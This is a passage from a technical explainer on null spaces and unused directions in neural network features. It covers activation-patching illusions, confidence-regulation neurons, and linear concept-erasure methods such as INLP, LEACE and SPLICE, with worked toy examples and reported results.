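
For a direction *n* of length one, *nᵀMn* is the average squared rate at which the outputs change along *n*. The eigenvectors of *M* are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is this average along its eigenvector. If the two inputs above are equally common, *M* has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with eigenvalues of about 1.31 and 0.19. Each input has an inert direction, but neither eigenvalue is zero, because a direction lies in the null space of *M* only if it is inert for every input. For the last layer, *M* is *WᵀW*, and its eigenvectors are the directions from the singular value decomposition of the readout.

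### Two ways to estimate what later layers ignore

Anthes and colleagues wanted to know which weight changes in a deep network would leave an earlier task undisturbed. Using the earlier task's data, they computed the gradient of that task's loss with respect to each layer's weights in the trained network. They then applied a singular value decomposition to the gradients and kept the directions that together explained 99.9 per cent of the variance. They call the space spanned by these directions the functional range, and the remaining directions the functional null space. Both consist of changes to the weights rather than to the features.

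Confining new learning to the functional null space preserved performance on the earlier task almost completely, even though the features of that task's images still moved somewhat within the directions visible to its readout. The space that matters for a task therefore appears to be smaller than the readout's visible space. This is plausible because some changes in the logits, such as an equal rise in all of them, do not affect the loss, and the data may not occupy every visible direction.

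The method is computationally demanding because each direction has one number per weight, which is a million numbers for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Anthes and colleagues deliberately used a narrow network, with 8 to 32 channels in its convolutional layers. They also needed the earlier task's data, and they recomputed the estimate every 200 training steps because it was only valid near the current weights. Another limitation is that the estimate depends mostly on examples with large errors, since the gradient of the loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches one.

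Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, work with features instead of weights, and combine how much a direction varies with how much it matters later:

1. Find the principal components of a layer's activations, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian from these rescaled features to the features of the next layer for each data point, and average *JᵀJ*.
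3. Use the eigenvectors of the average as the new features, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and scale the others by their effect.
4. Start at the final layer and work backwards, so that each layer's features are ranked by their effect on features that the method has already selected.

In the previous section's example of three unrelated features, this would drop the feature that is always 0, because it never varies, and the feature with the largest variance, because its weight is 0. Only the feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 100 would remain.

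Taking the Jacobian all the way to the final layer gave similar results to taking it only one layer ahead, but required more compute.

They tested the method on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In a rough hand count of the leading features in the middle layer, 14 principal components across the five networks seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 features from the new method. In small CIFAR-10 classifiers, the method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis spread the distinction over several. Setting the coordinate along this direction to its average for the correct category raised one network's accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This correction gives the network part of the answer, but it could raise accuracy only if later layers use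 that direction.

The method failed on GPT-2 Small, where its directions were overall no easier to interpret than principal components. The first four tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. The researchers suspect that language models use superposition, representing more concepts than they have dimensions through overlapping directions that are rarely active together. The method cannot separate such concepts because it returns at most one feature per dimension.

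Superposition would also make an averaged null space less useful. If 100 concepts share ten dimensions and only one or two are active at a time, most directions may have no effect for a given input. But every direction may matter for some inputs, and then *M* has no zero eigenvalue.

### How a null direction can change a model's confidence

The last step of a language model is again a single matrix, called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix has 768 columns and many more rows, so its shape doesn't guarantee any null directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) still found about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits, because the matrix's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th.

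Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons in the model's last layer that add activity almost exclusively along these directions. These neurons have unusually large output weights. Weight decay normally shrinks weights that serve no purpose, so the large weights suggested that the neurons did something useful.

The explanation is a normalisation step between the last layer and the unembedding. It subtracts the average of a state's entries, then divides the state by their standard deviation. (Some models, such as Llama, only rescale.) A neuron can therefore affect the probabilities without adding anything in a visible direction:

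1. The neuron adds a vector in the effective null space to the token's state, which makes the state longer.
2. Normalisation divides the whole state by a larger number, so the visible component shrinks.
3. The unembedding turns the smaller visible component into logits that lie closer together.
4. The softmax then gives more even probabilities, usually with the same token on top.

For example, suppose a state has three features, normalisation divides the state by its length, and the logits of two tokens are ten times the first two normalised features. The third feature is the null component, and the table shows what happens if a neuron adds 12 to it.

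| State | Length | After normalisation | Logits | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 8 and 6 | 88% |
| (4, 3, 12) | 13 | (0.31, 0.23, 0.92) | 3.1 and 2.3 | 68% |

A Jacobian computed at (4, 3, 0) would not show this effect. Adding 1 to the third feature lengthens the state only from 5 to about 5.1, and the rate of change of the length at that point is exactly zero. The local null space therefore contains this direction, although a long step along it makes the model much less confident.

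Where one splits the features also matters. After normalisation, the null component can't affect the logits, but it has already affected the scale of the visible component, so it was important that the DinoViT analysis in the previous section split the class token after normalisation.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They repeated the test with the normalisation factor fixed at its original value. In the example above, fixing the factor at 5 would keep the logits at 8 and 6. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six neurons they had selected, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma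 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but limits it when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect was especially large on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. The researchers gave the model sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the predictions in the second half fell by up to 70 per cent. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition greatly reduced the neuron's activity, so the neuron seems to respond to their output.

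A model can also lower its confidence through directions outside the unembedding's null space. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that shift the predictions towards or away from each token's frequency in ordinary text. An analysis that only multiplied each neuron's output by the unembedding would find these neurons but miss those that act through normalisation.

### Patching a direction that the network may not use

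Huang and Chang copied whole vectors from one run into another to test whether a model used information. This method, called activation patching, also works on a single direction. Let *v* be a unit vector, and let *p* and *p′* be the coordinates along *v* in the run being changed and the run being copied from. The patch replaces the features *z* with *z + (p′ − p)v*.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the direction seems to have no role in the network's usual computation. This only requires that the direction's coordinate differ between the two inputs and that moving along the direction affect the output. The sum of two unrelated directions can meet both conditions if one varies with the input but lies in the null space of all later computation, and the other affects the output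 but never varies on normal inputs.

A version of their toy network turns a number *x* into three features, (*x*, 0, *x*), and reads them out with weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is *x*. The first feature varies but has a weight of 0, and the second has a weight of 2 but is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output. The table shows the effect of patching from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1.

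| Copied from the run with *x* = 5 | Features | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third feature | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second features | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying the first two features in full has no effect, but copying one combination of them gives the output for *x* = 5. This patch activates the second feature, which is always inactive on normal inputs.

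Makelov and colleagues expect many such directions in transformers. Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a small two-layer network called an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so the null space of its output matrix has at least 2,304 dimensions.

The researchers looked for a real case in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, which the model has to complete with the recipient's name. Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 Small does this, and one MLP in the middle of the network seemed to play almost no part. According to an early account of the experiment, copying all of that MLP's hidden activations from a sentence with the names in the other order increased the correct name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.4 logits, while copying only one learned direction decreased it by about 1.3. Removing the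 part of the direction in the MLP's null space made its effect about 3.3 times smaller. The researchers also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights, which suggests that the direction depended more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything the MLP had learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find directions, object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, the features of normal inputs usually have a null component, so a direction that correctly describes a network's computation may have one too. A test that compares a patch along a direction with a patch along only its visible part may therefore reject correct directions.

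Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the toy network. The visible part of the third feature's direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along it gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. By the same calculation, the visible part of the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so the correct direction does worse on the test. They add that rescaling the parts to length one, as they say the original code does, would make the problem worse. In this example, rescaling removes the problem, since the patched features become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the illusory direction then passes as well, because a readout with one output has only one visible direction, so the test fails to separate the correct direction from the illusory one here with or without rescaling.

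The disagreement also depends on which parts of a network count as its natural units. The toy network's second feature is dormant when features are considered individually. But if one measures the first two features along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) instead, those directions contribute *x* and −*x* to the output, so the network computes *x* − *x* + *x* and the patch changes only the first term. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is equivalent, but find it implausible that so many MLPs contain pathways that cancel perfectly. Wu and colleagues consider such pathways a real and interesting part of the network's structure.

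Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. Patching single directions in the MLPs produced the intended name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, whereas GPT-2 completes 91.6 per cent of the original sentences correctly. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the patch shifted the logits, which can shift substantially without changing the top answer. The example is therefore better evidence that a direction can have a misleading effect than that it can control the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues still consider patching useful, but recommend checking which later components produce the effect. They used such checks to support another direction for the same information, in the model's main stream of activations.

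### When unnatural features are harmless

Patched features can differ from any that normal inputs produce, as (3, 2, 1) does in the toy network. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common ways of changing a model's features produce such differences, and asked when the differences matter.

They treat the rest of the network as a function *ψ* and define its behavioural null space, for a chosen set of feature vectors, as all changes *v* for which *ψ(z + v) = ψ(z)* for every *z* in the set. Unlike a local null space, this covers changes of any size. Despite its name, it need not be a subspace. In the ReLU example at the start of this section, adding (0, 1) to the features (2, −1) leaves the output at 2, but adding (0, 3) raises it to 4.

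A change in the behavioural null space does not invalidate claims about what the rest of the network outputs for those inputs. However, it may alter several layers before its effects disappear, so it can still mislead researchers about what happens in those layers.

Other changes can activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that normal inputs from the same class leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small ReLU network that recognises class A when at least one of three hidden units is active. Inputs from class A activate only the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. The researchers then added the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B. The network classified both as class A, as expected, but one of them activated the third unit, which no real input from class A activates. Someone who looked only at the network's output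 would wrongly conclude that the change had reproduced the usual mechanism.

A change may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the third unit's activity brings a third class, C, closer to its threshold. The patched input still gives A in many contexts, but it now gives C when the context signal is between 0.75 and 1, which is too weak to produce C on its own. Testing every context is impossible in practice.

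As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to the search for directions. The term keeps patched features close to normal features with the same intended properties. On a model with seven billion parameters, it reduced the difference between patched and normal features without lowering the accuracy of the patches. In a synthetic task, it also helped directions found on one set of classes work on another. But the researchers note that a smaller difference doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general test for which differences are harmful.

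### Features of the data or features of the model

Many methods, such as principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, search for a network's concepts in the activations of a single layer. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and describes each activation vector using only a few of them. Some interpretability researchers argue that these methods are likely to find features of the data rather than of the model, because activations can have structure that no later layer uses.

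For example, suppose every input is a pair of numbers lying on a complicated curve, but the network processes the two numbers separately and doesn't use the curve. The curve would still appear in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder might assign a direction to each small segment of it.

Methods for finding features can also divide information differently from the network. Suppose that the inputs are red or blue squares and circles, and that later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe each input with two active features, such as "red" and "square", or with one, "red square". Because it is designed to use as few active features as possible, it will tend to learn the combined features, regardless of how later layers use the information.

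A third example, directly about null spaces, is a network that approximates *x*² by adding up ten ReLU units with different weights. The next layer uses only one combination of the ten activations. The other nine dimensions are by-products, but they vary with *x* and may look meaningful. In this small case, the weights show which direction matters. In a large network, thousands of such calculations may share the same units, so a by-product of one can overlap with the result of another.

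One reply is that a description can be useful even if it doesn't match how the network represents things. If we know that a model represents red squares, we know something about what it can distinguish, even if it handles colour and shape separately. Supporters of the argument answer that individual neurons also give a complete description of the activations, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to make the computation easier to follow.

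Others suggest changing or deleting a feature to see whether the output responds. This can expose a feature the network ignores, but it may not distinguish the right direction from one close to it, and patching can activate normally dormant pathways. Another suggestion is to analyse gradients along with activations. That works for the *x*² example, where the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations always points along the one useful direction.

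The Local Interaction Basis applied this last suggestion, and its results only partly support the argument. Using information about later layers removed unused features in the small addition networks but did not make features easier to understand in GPT-2 Small, so ignoring later layers cannot be the only problem with activation-based methods. Analysing weights without any data also has a weakness, because we can't tell from the weights alone what the inputs represent.

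## Finding and removing the directions that carry a chosen attribute

To delete a particular attribute from the features, such as the gender of the person a text describes, one can use labels for that attribute to train a classifier that predicts it from the features. The features are then projected onto the null space of this classifier, rather than that of the network's own weights as before. The projection deletes whatever the classifier used, even if the task's readout uses it too.

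In the toy network of the first section, the readout gives the colour a weight of 0.2 and ignores the texture. Deleting the readout's null component would therefore remove the texture but leave the colour. To remove the colour, we could train a classifier to predict it and project the features onto that classifier's null space, which would also change the readout's score. According to *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), Xu and colleagues deleted the null component of a task's classifier in 2017 to protect privacy, but this method can't remove an attribute that the classifier relies on.

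### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel and colleagues developed the second approach into an algorithm called iterative null-space projection, or INLP. Unlike censoring during training, it works on the features of a finished network:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features.
2. Project every feature vector onto the null space of the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives every input the same score.
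3. Train a new classifier on the projected features. It can often still beat guessing, because several directions may each carry part of the attribute.
4. Project onto the directions that all the classifiers so far ignore. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

Each new classifier's weights are perpendicular to those of all earlier classifiers, so the successive projections combine into a single projection onto the intersection of the classifiers' null spaces. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension.

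The researchers first tried INLP on GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed vector. A linear classifier separated words associated with men from words associated with women with 100 per cent accuracy before the projection and 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds. Ten rounds lowered the accuracy to 54.4 per cent. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7 per cent, so gender is spread over more directions than people would think to list.

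INLP was also applied to biographies encoded by BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. With 300 classifiers, the average gap between men and women in how often a readout recognised their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the readout's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

Removing an attribute may not require many rounds of INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds with a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the similarities between other words.

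### Erasing an attribute in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why averages are enough. They prove that linear probes can't improve on a constant guess exactly when every value of the attribute has the same average feature vector. This is the same as saying that every feature has zero covariance with the attribute. The proof that equal averages are sufficient has three steps:

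1. A linear probe's average score over a group of inputs equals its score for the group's average feature vector.
2. Probes usually train on a convex loss, such as cross-entropy. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score.
3. If all the groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score. No probe can then have a lower loss than one that gives that score to every input.

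Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can lower its cross-entropy loss by giving a little weight to the difference.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the features least, measured by the mean squared distance. Suppose the attribute has two values, coded as numbers. Let *μ* be the average feature vector, *Σ* the covariance matrix of the features, and *c* the vector of covariances between each feature and the attribute. The formula then reduces to

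*r(z) = z − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)*

The expression *cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)* is the best linear prediction of the attribute from the features, minus the attribute's average. The edit subtracts just enough of *c* to make this prediction the same for every input.

Belrose and colleagues give an example in which an object's shape and colour are independent, and each is either +1 or −1. There are two features: the first is the shape, and the second is the shape plus the colour. The aim is to erase the colour.

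| Shape | Colour | Features | One round of INLP | Deleting the difference in averages | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The second feature minus the first gives the colour exactly, so a probe for colour uses the direction (−1, 1). But the average vectors of the two colours differ along (0, 1). INLP deletes only the probe's direction, so the averages still differ afterwards, with both features averaging 0.5 for one colour and −0.5 for the other. A second round would delete the only remaining direction, which would also remove the shape.

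LEACE and the single projection both delete the direction in which the averages differ. The single projection sets the second feature to zero, which causes a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second feature with its best estimate from the first, which causes a mean squared change of 1. LEACE is therefore an oblique projection, meaning that it moves points onto a subspace along a direction that isn't perpendicular to that subspace.

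LEACE reduced linear classifiers of gender to chance on BERT's encodings of biographies, and it changed the encodings less than INLP had to for the same result. The accuracy of the profession readout fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen vectors, and in some language models it made the features at certain layers grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection when the total variance would otherwise rise.

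### Deleting an attribute to test whether a model uses it

Erasing a property from a model's features and measuring how much its performance suffers can also show whether the model uses information that a probe can decode. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Its accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal.

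| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
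| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can easily find where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. The model's last step apparently doesn't depend on it, though earlier layers might. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property harmed word prediction, but six cases are too few to rule out a correlation.

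Removing random directions is an essential control because BERT's features have only 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 of them would cripple the model whatever they contained. Only the extra damage beyond the random case counts as evidence that the model uses the property. This extra damage is 28 points for coarse parts of speech but only five for grammatical roles. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing grammatical roles and removing random directions both left an accuracy of 4.7 per cent, so that test could not show whether BERT uses grammatical roles.

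A second control tests whether the projection removed more than the chosen property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra features and retrained its last step. In the unmasked tests, accuracy returned to at least 92.7 per cent for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 73.8 per cent, so removing grammatical role had also destroyed other useful information.

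Belrose and colleagues repeated the test for parts of speech with LEACE, a gentler method of erasure. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at the sixth layer. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect before the eighth layer, and did the most damage at the eleventh. The layer at which BERT seems to rely most on parts of speech therefore depends on the method of erasure.

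They then erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models, fitting the edit for each layer after applying the earlier ones. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces left the loss at 0.69. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the same covariance directions by an orthogonal projection, raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. These models clearly use linear information about parts of speech, but SAL alone would have made them seem much more dependent on it.

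### When the attribute predicts the label

Random directions can't control for damage to features that are correlated with the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma analyse this problem in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* and prove that a probe may use features of the main task even when the attribute's own features are enough to predict it perfectly.

For example, suppose the sign of the first feature gives an object's colour, and the second feature is 1 for squares and −1 for circles. Nine in ten red objects are squares, and nine in ten blue objects are circles.

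| Object | Share | Features | One round of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| Red circle | 5% | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1.8, −1.8) |
| Blue circle | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Blue square | 5% | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1.8, 1.8) |

A probe could identify every colour from the first feature alone, with the closest objects at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Adding the two features increases that distance to about 1.41. Standard training favours the wider margin, so the probe also uses shape. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which sends 90 per cent of the objects to the same point. If a readout that uses only the second feature guesses the shapes of those objects, its overall accuracy on shape falls from 100 to 55 per cent. A second round removes the remaining direction and lowers that accuracy to 50 per cent.

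This readout never used the colour feature, but amnesic probing with INLP would suggest that it depended on colour. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds can't undo the damage of the first, and that enough rounds can shrink every feature vector to zero. They also found the problem in experiments on four datasets. As the correlation between attribute and label grew, INLP removed more of the task's features, until the main classifier performed no better than chance. Even when a classifier had not used the attribute, INLP produced one that either used it or was less accurate.

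Ravfogel and colleagues' results show a similar trend. They trained a classifier to judge whether tweets were happy or sad while varying how strongly the writer's race correlated with the answer. With no correlation, INLP lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of happy tweets and 20 per cent of sad ones came from Black writers, it lowered accuracy from 84 to 67 per cent. Some loss was inevitable because race now helped predict the answer. But the classifier had reached 76 per cent when race didn't help, so losing that information hardly explains a fall to 67.

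LEACE does less harm in the table. The second feature keeps the right sign for every object, but for the common objects it shrinks to a fifth of its original size, so a little noise could change the answer. It shrinks because most red objects are squares. The average vectors of the two colours therefore also differ in their shape information, and LEACE removes part of that difference.

### Preserving the task's covariance

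Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to prevent this. Let *c* again hold the covariances between the features and the attribute, and let *d* hold those between the features and the task's label. Their method, SPLICE, uses a matrix *P* that satisfies

*Pc* = 0 and *Pd = d*

The first condition erases the attribute for linear probes, as in LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between the features and the label unchanged. Of the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the features least. Both conditions can hold only if *c* and *d* point in different directions. For attributes and labels with several values, *c* and *d* become matrices, and their column spaces must have no direction in common.

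In the example, LEACE lowers the covariance between the second feature and the shape from 1 to 0.36, whereas SPLICE keeps it at 1. But SPLICE changes the features more, with a mean squared change of 5.8 compared with 2.1 for LEACE. It moves the red circles, for instance, from (3, −1) to (−3, −5).

Holstege and colleagues measured the same effect in BERT's features for biographies, with gender as the attribute and whether the person was a professor as the label. When the two matched 90 per cent of the time, LEACE left 7 per cent of the squared length of the task covariance, and SAL left 0.1 per cent. When this correlation was strong, a readout retrained on SPLICE's features was more accurate than one retrained on the other methods' features, including on the group where it performed worst.

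They also tested Llama language models on sentences about people with various jobs. Some job titles, such as "waitress", state the person's gender, while others, such as "plumber", only carry a stereotype. Each title had one score for its factual association with men and another for its stereotypical association with men. They aimed to erase the stereotype from the last layer while keeping the stated gender.

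Before erasure, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. All three methods reduced this factor to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. The table gives the corresponding factor for the factual score.

| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
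| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than the other methods in every model. However, it strengthened the effect considerably in the two Llama 2 models, so preserving a covariance doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. For Llama 2 7B, LEACE came closer to the original factor.

The benefit disappears if the readout is retrained without a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE, LEACE and SAL then give identical predictions, because all three delete the same directions and differ only in where they place what remains. In the example, both LEACE and SPLICE place all the objects on a line, with the rare objects nine times as far from zero as the common ones. A new readout can undo the difference in scale between the two methods. The choice of method matters when the readout stays fixed or when its training penalises large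 weights.

On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions, SPLICE did only about as well as LEACE. On a test of matching pronouns to professions, it beat the other methods in two of three Llama models, but its accuracy fell when the researchers applied it to more layers of Llama 2 7B. The researchers have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

### What nonlinear probes can still recover

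Features can still carry an attribute when its groups have equal averages. In the second example, LEACE gives the red objects and the blue objects the same average, (0, 0), but each of the four kinds of object still has its own feature vector. A nonlinear probe can learn which vectors belong to which colour and so identify every object's colour.

A single-threshold rule that calls an object red whenever the second feature is positive is right 90 per cent of the time. Training a linear probe with a convex loss doesn't lead to this rule, because the exceptions lie nine times as far from zero as the other objects, and the loss they add cancels the gain from classifying the others correctly. Belrose and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies to a probe's loss, not to the accuracy of every possible linear rule.

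No eraser can avoid this problem entirely. Nine in ten squares are red and nine in ten circles are blue, so a decoder that can read the shape can guess the colour with 90 per cent accuracy. To hide the colour from every possible decoder, an eraser would also have to remove much of the information about shape.

Real features also keep nonlinear traces of the attribute. After 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so failure with one nonlinear probe doesn't show that the attribute is gone.

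Decisions can also depend on information that linear erasure leaves behind, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession readout on features without linear gender information, the gap between men and women rose from 0.084 to 0.158, still below the original 0.198. The later layers of a deep network are also nonlinear and may recover information that a linear probe can't.

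*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP to nonlinear probes. Let *f(z)* be the log-odds that a neural probe assigns to the attribute, which is zero when the probe is undecided. Each feature vector moves to

*z − f(z)∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²*

The gradient *∇f(z)* is the direction in which the probe's log-odds rise fastest. The step moves *z* to where the probe would give both classes equal probability if it were linear near *z*. If the probe is linear and has no bias term, the step projects *z* onto the probe's null space. With a nonlinear probe, different inputs move in different directions, so the features don't lose a dimension in each round.

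This method still depends on the probes it trains against. Belrose and colleagues noted in 2023 that erasure designed for nonlinear probes based on one kernel did not transfer well to other families of nonlinear probes. They conjectured that no practical method can protect an attribute from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Features could in principle hold the attribute in encrypted form, and erasing it would then probably be at least as hard as decoding it.

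### Separate subspaces for two tasks

One can also try to find a subspace for each of two tasks and examine what remains, instead of erasing one attribute and keeping everything else. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* applies this approach to ten recurrent networks of 256 units. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which of the two to report.

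The method learns an invertible matrix that rewrites the network's state as three blocks of coordinates. A linear readout of the first block must solve the motion task, and a linear readout of the second must solve the colour task. The third block, the residual, contains what the other two leave out. To test the result, the researchers set one block to zero at every time step while the network ran. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

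| Block deleted | Motion accuracy (%) | Colour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Deleting the motion or colour block mainly harmed the task that relies on that attribute. Selecting units or rotating the coordinates did not separate the two tasks in this way, so the motion and colour directions are not perpendicular.

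A flexible matrix might produce such a split by chance, so the researchers also tried random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts, and matrices trained on shuffled answers. Each split's score was the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. The learned matrices scored 0.26 on average, those trained on shuffled answers 0.01, and the random ones less than 0.001.

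By contrast, deleting the single direction from which a probe best read the motion evidence, or the equivalent direction for colour, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These directions accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the motion evidence and 76 per cent of the variance in the colour evidence, but the network could evidently do without either one because other directions carried enough of the same information.

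Deleting the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, although the method had already found a subspace sufficient for each. The researchers conclude that the residual contains or supports task information that is shared or redundant. Part of the drop may instead come from disrupting the network's dynamics, since the deletion alters the state at every step. Deleting random subspaces of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

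## Noise and unfamiliar inputs

Erasing an attribute requires labels for it, and random noise has none. A readout still processes noise like any other change to the features, so only the part of the noise outside the readout's null space changes the logits.

### How much noise reaches the output

Suppose noise adds a random vector *ε* to the features *z*. It averages zero, and its covariance matrix *C* holds the variance of the noise in each feature and the covariance between features. The noise shifts the logits by *Wε*. The average squared length of this shift is the total variance of the output noise:

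average of ‖*Wε*‖² = average of trace(*WεεᵀWᵀ*) = trace(*WCWᵀ*)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first step holds because the squared length of any vector *v* is the trace of *vvᵀ*, and the second because the average of *εεᵀ* is *C*. If all the noise lies in the null space, then *WC* = 0 and the output noise is zero.

In the small readout from the null-space section, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the effect of noise depends heavily on its direction.

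| Noise in the three features | Total variance in the features | Total variance in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with variance 1 in each | 3 | 4 |
| Only along (1, 1, −1), the null direction | 3 | 0 |
| Only along (1, 1, 2), the strongest direction | 3 | 9 |

Each feature has a variance of 1 in the first two rows, so measuring the features one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference between those rows. When the noise is independent, a third of it lies in the null space, but the total variance still grows from 3 to 4 because the readout amplifies noise along its strongest direction.

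At least 1,048 of the 2,048 directions in ResNet-50 are null, so if noise has equal variance in every direction, about 51 per cent of its energy (its average squared length) lies in the null directions. Real noise is rarely so even; noise in an image, for example, passes through the earlier layers, which stretch it in some directions and shrink it in others.

### What deleting the null component can improve

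Deleting the null component would remove half the noise but would not make the classifier more accurate, because that component already has no effect on the readout's predictions.

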